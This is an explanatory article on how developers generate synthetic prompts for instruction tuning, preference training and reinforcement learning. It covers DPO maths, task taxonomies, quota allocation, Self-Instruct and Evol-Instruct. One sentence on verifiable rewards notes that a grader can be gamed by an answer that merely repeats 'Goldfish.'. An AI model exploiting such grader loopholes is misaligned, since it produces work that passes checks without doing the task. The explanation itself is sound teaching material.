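# Generating Synthetic Prompts for Instruction and Preference Training Data

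## What training prompts are and why models now write them

A training prompt is an input that developers use to teach a language model how to respond. It may be a bare question or include an instruction, a document to work from, or the earlier turns of a conversation. A synthetic prompt is one that a language model wrote, sometimes the same model that later trains on it.

Language models are trained in two phases, and prompts matter in the second. In the first, pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly web pages. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but can only continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy.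 The second phase, post-training, is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful. A post-trained model will answer that the capital is Paris.

Post-training used to be a fairly light finishing step. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. By that estimate, post-training's share rose from about 5% in early 2024 to about 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining's fell from 67% to 7%.

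### Three uses of one prompt

Post-training has three main methods, and each pairs the prompt with something different. One prompt from Lambert's textbook can work for all three, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, pairs the prompt with an answer. A person or a model (the teacher) writes a poem that keeps to the rule, and training makes that poem more probable, token by token, after that prompt. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the same as in pretraining except that developers mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss. The model therefore learns to produce answers, not to predict what users will ask, and a prompt affects the model indirectly, through the answers it brings into the data. As rules of thumb, Lambert suggests that about a million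 prompts make a good base for the later stages, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that, and that the best prompts resemble the tasks the finished model will be used for.

Preference training attaches two answers to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert made such a pair by giving the goldfish prompt to GPT-4.5 twice, once with the rule about the letter g and once without it. The first poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The second opens "In circles bright" and breaks the rule with its first word. Both poems go into the data under the prompt with the rule, since without it the second poem would have nothing wrong with it. Nobody had to compare the poems, because the way Lambert made them determines which one is chosen. For most prompts, a paid annotator or a judge has to compare the answers. A judge is a general language model that grades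 or compares answers on request. The chosen answer only has to be the better of the two, so both may be correct or both wrong.

Reinforcement learning pairs each prompt with a grader instead of an answer. The target model (the one being trained) writes several poems, the grader scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring poems more probable. For the goldfish prompt, the grader can be a few lines of code that split a poem into sentences and check their first letters. Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their 2024 work on Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Such a grader covers only what its code checks, so the word "Goldfish." repeated eight times would pass. When a simple rule can't capture quality, developers can use a reward model, which outputs a score for any answer, or give a judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted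 criteria for that one prompt.

### How a model learns from pairs

Preference pairs are also what developers train reward models on. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is the better:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

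Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and both answers share a prompt, so adding a constant to every score under that prompt doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine how a score of 3 for a goldfish poem compares with a score of 3 for tax advice, which matters when reward scores are used to rank prompts rather than answers.

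Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dates from 2023 and does without the separate reward model. It adjusts the target model on the pairs directly. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of an answer:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

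- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the target model from before this stage.
- $\Delta(y_c)$ measures how far training has raised the chosen answer above its starting probability, and $\Delta(y_r)$ does the same for the rejected answer.
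- $\beta$ is a number that the developer sets. A larger value holds the model closer to the reference.
- Training minimises the average of $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ over all the pairs in the dataset.

At the start the two models are identical, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the g poem by 2 and lowers that of the other poem by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. The weight on further updates from this pair also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.38, so pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight.

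The formula comes from a standard problem in reinforcement learning: find the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\,[\Delta^*(y) + \log Z(x)]$, where $\Delta^*$ is $\Delta$ with the best model $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi_\theta$. When this reward is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel because both answers respond to the same prompt. If the good and bad answers came from different prompts, their $Z$ terms would differ and not cancel, and DPO would not work.

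A known weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one drops further. Lambert calls this a core issue with DPO and a possible reason why methods that sample fresh answers during training can do better.

### Prompts, answers and labels

A set of preference pairs can vary in three separate ways. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write them as three distributions. A prompt $x$ comes from a distribution $\mu$, two answers come from a model $\pi$ given that prompt, and a label $c$ comes from a preference distribution $p^*$:

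$$P(x,y_1,y_2,c) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi(y_2\mid x)\;p^*(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

Generating prompts is a way of choosing $\mu$.

Kim and colleagues think labels are the main concern because annotators disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, judges and reward models make errors, and collecting more data fixes neither problem. By contrast, the developer controls the process that produces prompts and answers, so uncertainty about them shrinks as the data grows. This seems right about sampling noise, but drawing more prompts from $\mu$ does not help if $\mu$ represents the wrong tasks.

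$\mu$ also can't be treated separately from the other two factors, because both depend on $x$. Without the rule about the letter g, both poems would satisfy the goldfish prompt, readers might well split between them, and $p^*$ would be near one half. At exactly one half, the expected DPO loss is lowest when the gap is zero, which is where training starts, so the model learns nothing from the pair on average and the pair's label is noise. With the rule, a short program can determine which poem is better. The prompt also affects the answers themselves. If the target model always solves a given arithmetic problem, both answers will be correct and differ in little but style.

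The formula idealises current practice by drawing both answers from one model. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer is then labelled as the better one because of its source, but whether it is actually better still depends on the prompt.

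### Why models write the prompts

The obvious reason to have models write prompts is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. Labeling a million pairs would therefore cost at least $1 million with people and less than $10,000 with a model. These prices are for labels, not prompts, but a hard mathematics problem written by an expert probably costs more than a label. Human data is also slow to obtain. A contract worth about $500,000 may deliver in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

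Privacy is another reason to have models write prompts. Requests from real users would be the most realistic prompts, but people put private matters into them. *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* points out that synthetic data avoids relying on user data. It also avoids some copyright problems. The privacy advantage shrinks if the developer shows the generator (the model that writes the prompts) real user requests as examples, since details from them can carry over into the new prompts.

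Generators can also supply rare kinds of request. A kind that makes up one in 100,000 real requests will appear about ten times in a million logged prompts, while a developer can ask a generator for a thousand examples. But the developer has to specify which kind to generate. Models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to lose rare facts and styles first, an effect called model collapse. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert calls this worry outdated because developers can mostly prevent collapse by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering hard. That is a fair reply to the strongest version of the worry, but it also means that developers have to work deliberately to keep the data varied.

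The last reason is a shortage of existing tasks. Pretraining could draw on text that people had already published for other purposes, such as the roughly 10 petabytes in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that post-training has no comparable source, because it needs tasks rather than documents. A reinforcement learning task needs an environment, an intent, tools and a grader. People carry out tasks all the time, but the circumstances are gone afterwards, and hardly anyone records the tasks in a form that a model could attempt. Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions, descriptions of problems and automatic tests. Even so, about 90,000 proposed code changes yielded only 2,294 usable tasks for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Hall concludes that building tasks is closer to manufacturing than to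 curation.

Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, adds that other young labs get around the shortage by buying closed datasets from brokers. Hall and Feuer have a stake in the argument because both write for Open Athena, which develops open models and would gain from a public stock of tasks. The argument is also stronger for tasks that need an environment and a grader than for plain questions, since large public sets of plain questions already exist. Still, the account of what a task needs explains why so much newer work on synthetic prompts produces tests, files and reference answers along with the wording.

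People still write some training prompts. Apart from preference labels, Lambert names writing prompts and setting tasks at the limit of models' ability as the main things developers still buy from people. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, expect relying on people to get harder, since expert time is scarce and human feedback becomes less informative as models approach human level. Generating prompts with a model doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because a person or another system still has to be able to tell whether the model's answers to its hardest problems are correct.

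### From task collections to pipelines

Around 2021 researchers assembled the first large instruction sets, including FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions, largely by rewriting existing language tasks as instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were still among the best. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) instead used 52,000 examples made in the style of Self-Instruct, a method in which a model reads a few example prompts and writes more. UltraFeedback, from the same year, was the first prominent set of preference pairs labeled by a model. By Lambert's count, Tülu 3 (2024) reached about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a set for training reasoning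 models, reached 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. Most of this recent growth is therefore in the length of the answers. Lambert holds that models before GPT-4 could not reliably generate or supervise data, though Alpaca looks like a partial exception. In 2026 several labs train many specialist models and then merge their skills into one, and each specialist needs prompts for its own field.

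The work now usually runs in roughly this order:

1. Developers choose the kinds of task they want and the share of each, the category mix.
2. The generator writes prompts, starting from existing examples (seed prompts), templates, descriptions of imaginary users, or documents.
3. Each prompt gets what its task requires. A mathematics problem needs a reference answer, a coding task needs tests, and an open-ended request may need a rubric.
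4. The target model attempts the prompts, so that developers can set aside those that are too easy or too hard for it.
5. Developers check diversity (how much the prompts differ from one another) and coverage (how much of the intended range they reach).
6. Filters remove broken and duplicate prompts. Decontamination removes those that closely resemble test questions. The share that survives is the acceptance rate.
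7. For instruction tuning a teacher writes the answers. For preference training developers select prompts that will produce informative pairs, then collect and label the answers. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompts and their graders.
8. Developers train a model on the result and test it. A weak score in one kind of task sends them back to the category mix.

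## Choosing task categories and setting how many prompts each gets

Developers who ask a generator for varied prompts tend to get many prompts of the same few kinds. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on such a set can overfit the common tasks and do worse on the rest. Most developers therefore begin with a list of task categories, often arranged as a tree (a taxonomy). They give each category a quota, the number of prompts it should have in the finished set.

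### Lists from records of real use

A company that runs a chat service can count what its users ask for. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, sorts ChatGPT messages by topic and by intent: asking for information, doing (having ChatGPT produce something) or expressing a view or feeling. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were the most common topics, and that making and analysing images and other media had grown fastest, to 7.8% of messages.

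Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 kinds of output. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and technical work about a sixth. A list of outputs is easier to turn into prompts than a list of topics, because it specifies the kind of answer each prompt should ask for.

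Such figures depend heavily on the product. OpenAI's data exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding product, so they probably understate technical work. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The dates and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who matched the Claude figure would give coding about eight times the share of prompts as one who matched the ChatGPT figure.

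The mix of tasks people bring to a model also changes over time. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in about three months. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A list based on a single week of logs would reproduce that week's peculiarities in the training data. Even logs from a longer period will contain few tasks that current models do badly, because people mostly ask for things they expect a model to manage.

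### Lists from subjects and expert trees

A developer without logs can model task categories on the structure of education. *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) does this with GLAN, a method that needs no seed prompts. GPT-4 proposed fields of knowledge and work, and human annotators voted on which to keep, leaving 126 disciplines. GPT-4 then listed 100 to 200 subjects for each discipline and wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session.

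To make a prompt, a program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts, and GPT-4 writes a homework question that uses them. A session with five concepts allows 31 possible sets, and two such sessions allow 575 sets of two to five concepts that include at least one from each. Li and colleagues generated 10 million questions this way, roughly 400 to 800 per subject, and GPT-3.5 answered them.

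Training on this data raised Mistral 7B, an open base model, from 43.4% to 80.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 53.9% to 81.1% on a set of hard science questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 62.3% to 62.9%. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to work through questions rather than its factual knowledge, which is a little surprising for a method designed to cover all of human knowledge. WizardMath, a mathematics model built on the same base, did slightly better at mathematics but scored only 53.2% on the science questions.

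Experts can also write the tree by hand. *LAB* (2024) describes the approach behind InstructLab, an IBM and Red Hat project. Contributors attach a few example prompts to each leaf (a lowest-level category), and the teacher model generates new examples one leaf at a time, so even a rare leaf gets its own batch. The resulting 1.2 million samples are split almost evenly between knowledge and skills.

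The teacher was Mixtral, an open model weaker than GPT-4. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on data Mixtral generated scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a judge-graded conversation test. Meta's own chat version scored 6.65, and Orca-2, which learned from GPT-4, scored 6.15. Orca-2 still scored higher on GSM8K, 48.2% to 40.1%, so the wide tree did not make up for the weaker teacher in mathematics.

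### TaP, from a university catalogue to preference pairs

A list of subjects says little about kinds of task. Someone studying law may want a statute explained, a contract drafted or an argument criticised. TaP, the method of Jin and colleagues, gets at this by crossing subjects with question types, and it carries the process through to preference pairs in Chinese:

1. The developers start from China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees, which lists 816 subjects in 12 disciplines. They cut foreign languages down to 12 subjects, leaving 724.
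2. For each subject, the generator lists question types with short descriptions. Two follow-up requests ask for types not yet on the list.
3. The generator rewrites each description to make it clearer and closer to real life.
4. It writes a prompt from the subject, type and description, then checks whether anything is missing. A request to summarise an article, for example, needs the article. If something is missing, it writes the prompt again.
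5. A model checks whether a language model could carry out the request at all. If not, the generator revises the prompt, up to three times.
6. Sixty-five models answer each prompt. A clustering algorithm sorts the answers into five groups, and the developers keep one from each, always including GPT-4's.
7. GPT-4 compares the answers in pairs, scoring relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. The answer with the higher average becomes the chosen one.

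With GPT-4 as generator, this gave 19,840 question types (about 27 per subject), 27,715 prompts and 261,874 preference pairs.

The fifth step is a feasibility check, which removes prompts the model can't carry out. In a sample of 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged 29 impossible, and a manual review agreed with 99 of the 100 verdicts. But the feasibility check assumes a model that handles only text, has no live information and can't operate software. One rejected prompt asked for a terrain analysis with mapping software. Developers of agents in 2026 would want that prompt, so a feasibility check has to describe the target model's tools, or it can delete a whole category.

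For instruction tuning, Jin and colleagues kept one prompt per question type, with GPT-4's answer, and trained five open base models on this TaP data. They compared the results with training on seven open Chinese datasets, using AlignBench, where a judge scores answers out of 10. With GPT-4o as judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.45 after training on the TaP data, 5.28 after training on the best open dataset, and 4.88 after training on BELLE, which is about 180 times larger than the TaP set.

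In Jin and colleagues' results, the TaP data did not always beat BELLE, although they write that it did so consistently. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Gemma-2-9B scored 4.37 after training on BELLE and 4.24 after training on TaP, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.06 with both.

The TaP preference pairs helped less than the TaP instruction data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.43 when it was trained on an open instruction set and then on TaP pairs with DPO, but 6.29 when it was first trained on TaP instructions, even with the weakest of the three preference sets.

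It is hard to say how much of this is due to the taxonomy. The teacher alone doesn't explain it, since Qwen2.5-7B reached only 5.10 when trained on one of the open sets that also has GPT-4 answers. But TaP's prompts are also long and detailed, averaging 379 tokens, which may have contributed, and no comparison model was trained on prompts that GPT-4 wrote without the taxonomy.

The catalogue clearly controlled the mix, since GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, as generators, produced nearly the same distribution across the 12 disciplines. That distribution largely follows the number of degrees the catalogue lists in each discipline, so a discipline with many degrees gets many prompts whether or not people ask about it. GLAN similarly keeps subjects that appear under several disciplines, such as calculus, because Li and colleagues reasoned that repetition may reflect importance. Developers who reuse a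 category tree also adopt its weighting of topics unless they set their own proportions.

### Tagging existing prompts to find gaps

Developers who already have a large prompt set can derive the categories from it. In an early example, *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had a model label existing prompts with their topics and intentions, which produced about 6,600 tags. They then picked 6,000 varied and complex examples. Models trained on those examples beat open models of the time that had used far more data.

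Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, used tags to decide what to generate next. They started with about 7 million existing examples and had a model tag each with the knowledge and skills it requires. They merged tags with the same meaning and dropped any with fewer than 100 uses, which left 21,378 tags. Every prompt with a tag used fewer than 200 times became a seed, as did 30% of those with a tag used 200 to 500 times. They also added prompts to the seed set if they had more than four tags or were hard for a base model. A generator wrote harder variants of the seeds, which numbered about 1.2 million, and the finished set, Infinity Instruct Subject, has about 1.5 million prompts.

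Llama 3 8B trained on this set won 36.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a judged test of general requests, against 22.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. A smaller experiment gives better evidence for coverage because it holds the amount of data fixed. Du and colleagues built several subsets of 20,000 prompts each. They measured coverage by placing the prompts on a two-dimensional map of meaning and counting the occupied squares. Scores rose with both coverage and prompt difficulty, and coverage appeared to matter more at this size.

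However, tagging can miss rare tasks and can't identify absent ones. Du and colleagues discard tags with fewer than 100 uses as noise, so every category they keep has at least 100 examples. A task that doesn't appear in the original 7 million examples has no tag, so counting tags can't show that it is missing. Comparing the tags with an outside list, such as a subject catalogue or a usage log, can reveal these gaps.

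### Copying demand or filling weaknesses

The number of prompts in each category can match how often users make that kind of request, which follows Lambert's rule of thumb that the best prompts resemble the finished model's tasks. But many common requests are easy, and a model that already writes good emails gains little from another 10,000 email prompts. Giving more prompts to the model's weak skills targets areas with more room to improve, though hardly anyone may use some of those skills.

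A simple model shows how the two considerations combine. Let $w_i$ be the importance of category $i$, for example its share of real use. Suppose that each doubling of its prompts $n_i$ raises the model's score there by $g_i$ points. The total benefit is then $\sum_i w_i g_i \log_2 n_i$, and with $N$ prompts to divide, the best quotas are

$$n_i = N\,\frac{w_i\,g_i}{\sum_j w_j\,g_j}$$

Each quota is proportional to the category's importance multiplied by its gain from more data. If writing is 24% of use and gains half a point per doubling of data, while database queries are 2% of use and gain six points, both products are 0.12, so the two categories should get equal quotas. Matching quotas to usage is right only when every category gains equally. A developer has to estimate the gain per doubling, $g_i$, from small training runs. The formula also assumes that prompts in one category don't affect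 scores in another.

The Tülu 3 developers tested something close to that assumption in late 2024. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their full instruction-tuning mix, then repeated the training with one part of the mix removed each time.

| Part removed | Test with a large drop | Full mix | Without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user chats | AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 12 | 8 |
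| Safety prompts | Safety tests | 93 | 75 |
| Synthetic prompts based on imaginary users | IFEval (precise instructions) | 73 | 54 |
| Mathematics prompts | GSM8K | 76 | 64 |

The average over all tests fell by only one or two points each time, so a developer watching the average could have missed a 19-point loss in following precise instructions. Most of the losses were in skills close to the missing category, which supports setting each category's quota separately. The real chats also helped, although they weren't aimed at any single skill. These results come from one small model from 2024, but the 2026 practice of training a specialist model for each field relies on much the same separation between skills.

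To find weaknesses, Du and colleagues had their trained model answer test prompts drawn from the same distribution as their seeds. A stronger model compared each answer with a reference, identified the missing knowledge or skill, and wrote new training questions to cover it. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for questions about long documents. The developers used test failures to decide which document types and kinds of reasoning to add next, and accuracy on a long-document benchmark rose from 26% to 59% over successive rounds. Those rounds also changed the training, so the gain can't be attributed to the data alone.

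A low score in a category does not always mean it needs more prompts, since the reference answer may be wrong or the model may lack the underlying knowledge. A sensible compromise is to start from user demand, shift prompts towards categories where small training runs show gains, and set a minimum for rare categories where mistakes are serious. The mix can also differ between training stages. The prompts for Olmo 3's preference pairs, for example, were chosen separately.

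### Drawing attributes before calling the generator

Telling a generator to "make 10% of these about mathematics" is unreliable, because separate calls have no record of one another. A program can instead draw a category before each call and tell the generator only what to write in that call. NeMo Data Designer, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, does this by treating a dataset as a table with one row per example. It first fills the sampler columns by drawing values with probabilities the developer sets, then uses a template to insert those values into the generator's instructions.

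One row might draw these values:

- **Category:** writing and editing
- **Subtopic:** complaint letter, from a list that belongs to that category
- **Length:** under 40 words
- **Style:** blunt, with no capital letters
- **User type:** a tenant

The generator then writes the message this tenant would type. Because the subject is already set, the generator's own tendencies can't change the category mix.

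Drawing each attribute independently would produce odd combinations, such as a 15-word request meant to contain a full contract. The tool therefore lets one column's probabilities depend on another's value. It can also apply limits between columns, such as keeping an end date from coming before a start date. Greco and colleagues prefer this to generating bad combinations and discarding them, which can skew the remaining data.

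Two of their results support leaving such choices to a sampler. When they generated imaginary Americans with a language model alone, the set did not match even the age distribution of the US population. In early checkpoints of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, scores varied by up to 15 percentage points when the same question was worded differently. The developers then sampled instructions along six axes, including tone, strictness and ordering, and mixed them into the training data, which roughly halved the variation.

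Setting a quota for every combination of attributes is impractical. Five categories with 20 subtopics each, three lengths, four styles and five user types make 6,000 combinations, or about eight prompts per combination in a set of 50,000. A more practical approach is to fix the counts for categories and important subtopics, and to control only the overall proportions of the other attributes.

### A worked example with 50,000 prompts

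Sampling controls what the generator writes but not what survives the filters, and losses can be heavy: NVIDIA's developers kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidates for a set of database queries. If $a_i$ is the acceptance rate of category $i$, then

$$\text{raw prompts}_i = \frac{\text{kept prompts}_i}{a_i}$$

Suppose a developer wants to keep 50,000 prompts in five categories. All the numbers below, including the acceptance rates, are illustrative.

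| Category | First share | Minimum | Prompts to keep | Acceptance rate | Raw prompts needed | Kept when ignoring the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and advice | 40% | 10,000 | 17,000 | 85% | 20,000 | 21,795 |
| Writing and editing | 30% | 10,000 | 15,000 | 80% | 18,750 | 18,100 |
| Coding | 16% | 5,000 | 8,000 | 40% | 20,000 | 4,827 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 25,000 | 1,508 |
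| Exact format rules | 4% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 3,771 |
| Total | 100% | | 50,000 | 53% | 93,750 | about 50,000 |

The first shares would give format rules only 2,000 prompts. The minimum raises that to 5,000, and the developer takes the extra 3,000 from explanations, the largest category. Dividing each category's count by its acceptance rate then gives a total of 93,750 raw prompts. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the finished set but needs more raw prompts than any other category.

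The last column shows what happens if the developer generates prompts in the target proportions and stops once 50,000 have survived. With $s_i$ as the target share, the share that category $i$ actually gets is

$$\frac{s_i\,a_i}{\sum_j s_j\,a_j}$$

For mathematics this is $0.10 \times 0.20 / 0.663$, or 3% instead of 10%. Coding, mathematics and format rules all miss their minimums. The mistake is easy to overlook because the total is right and the run looks more efficient, needing only about 75,400 raw prompts.

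The same distortion can happen inside a category that meets its quota. Suppose half of the 25,000 raw mathematics prompts are easy and half are hard, and the filters accept 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The developer keeps 5,000 as planned, but 3,750 of them are easy. Keeping 2,500 of each would take about 8,300 easy and 25,000 hard raw prompts. Where filters reject hard or unusual prompts more often, each difficulty level needs its own acceptance rate.

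Developers have to estimate these rates from a trial run, and small trials are imprecise. If 40 of 200 trial prompts survive, the estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 26%. Getting 5,000 surviving prompts could then take from 19,500 to 35,000 raw prompts. It is safer to generate in batches, count the surviving prompts in each category and adjust the sampling weights before the next batch.

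## Writing new prompts from example prompts

Once each category has its quota, the generator has to write the prompts. The oldest way to guide it is to show it seed prompts. The generator can imitate them, rewrite them into harder versions, or analyse them and plan a new prompt.

### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, worked with GPT-3, a base model, so they gave it an unfinished list to continue. They and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example of its use, and put the instructions in a pool. The method then repeats these steps:

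1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier.
2. It prints them as a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and stops after "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list with up to seven new instructions.
3. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small set of possible answers) or as something else.
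4. GPT-3 writes an input and an answer for the instruction. Normally the input comes first. For classification tasks the answer comes first, because otherwise most inputs have the same answer. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
5. Filters drop instructions that are too long or too short, that mention images or graphs, or that closely resemble one already in the pool.
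6. The remaining instructions join the pool, where the next round may draw them as examples.

The resemblance test uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that comes from the grading of summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is

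$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Filtering with ROUGE-L, which here measures how many words two prompts share in the same order, can reject a different task and accept a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues kept an instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against everything in the pool. "Write a short poem about a goldfish" and "Write a short story about a goldfish" have seven words each and share six in order, so they score 12/14, or 0.86, and the filter would drop whichever came second. It would accept "Compose brief verses on someone's pet fish", which describes nearly the same task as the poem prompt but scores 0 against it.

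The process gave 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600. One of the researchers then checked 200 instructions, with one example of each:

| Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The instruction describes a valid task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The answer is correct and acceptable | 58% |
| All three | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at completing them, but training on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human data. Much of that gain was probably in form rather than knowledge, since GPT-3 without this training mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop where it should. In a separate test with human raters, the gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. When Wang and colleagues kept the prompts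 but had a stronger model rewrite the answers, the trained model did 10% better, which was early evidence for using a separate teacher model.

The audit also suggests a reason to keep human seeds in every call. If 8% of generated instructions are invalid, a call with two generated examples has a 15% chance of including at least one invalid example, and a call with eight has a 49% chance. The generator may then copy the fault into new prompts that later calls use as examples.

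### Evol-Instruct

A generator that imitates simple seed prompts mostly writes simple prompts. *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun et al., 2024) describes Evol-Instruct, a 2023 method in which a generator makes existing prompts harder over several rounds. It uses five operations to deepen a prompt and a sixth to broaden the set of prompts.

| Operation | What the generator does | Applied to "How do I boil an egg?" |
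|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Adds one more requirement | How do I boil an egg without a stove? |
| Deepen | Asks about more, or in more depth | How do I boil an egg, and why does the white set before the yolk? |
| Concretise | Replaces general terms with specific ones | How do I soft-boil a duck egg straight from the fridge? |
| Add reasoning steps | Makes the answer depend on several steps | How do I time three soft and three hard eggs so that all are hot at 8:00? |
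| Complicate the input | Adds data such as a table or code | Fill in the missing cooking times in this table. |
| Broaden | Writes a new, rarer prompt from the same field | How do I keep a baked custard from curdling? |

A program picks one of the six operations at random for each prompt in each round. Over four rounds, about 48% of prompts are never broadened and only grow harder. Each deepening step should make the prompt just "a bit harder" and add no more than 10 to 20 words. Xu and colleagues set this limit because they expected a set full of extremely complex prompts to make the trained model generalise worse.

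Three rounds might turn the question "How should I water my houseplants while I'm away?" into these:

1. After adding constraints: "How should I water my houseplants while I'm away for two weeks, without buying anything or asking a neighbour?"
2. After concretising: "How should I water a Boston fern, a peace lily and two cacti on a sunny windowsill while I'm away for two weeks, without buying anything or asking a neighbour?"
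3. After adding reasoning steps, the same question continues: "The fern needs 100 ml a day and the lily 300 ml a week. Will two one-litre bottles be enough?"

General advice would answer the original question. The last version also requires adding the fern's 1,400 ml to the lily's 600 ml, so two litres is exactly enough if the cacti can be watered later.

After each rewrite the same model answers the new prompt, and an elimination step discards the rewrite if any of these is true:

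- ChatGPT judges that the old and new prompts have the same requirements, depth and breadth.
- The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new prompt contains phrases copied from the rewriting instructions, such as "rewritten prompt".

The old prompt then goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

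Xu and colleagues evolved Alpaca's 52,000 prompts over four rounds into a set of 250,000. They trained one LLaMA 13B model on 70,000 of these and another on 70,000 prompts made with Alpaca's method. ChatGPT wrote the answers to both sets. The average score over nine tests was 59.0 with the evolved prompts and 43.4 with the others, and accuracy on GSM8K was 37% against 8%. Since the teacher and the number of prompts were the same, the prompts are the likely cause of the difference, though harder prompts also draw longer and more detailed answers for the model to imitate. Training on all 250,000 raised the average only to 60.3.

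The first version of *WizardLM* (2023) reports that, on the hardest prompts, human annotators preferred a smaller trained model's answers to ChatGPT's by 42.9% to 35.0%, while a GPT-4 judge preferred ChatGPT's. The paper attributes this disagreement partly to people's preference for tidy formatting.

### How evolution fails

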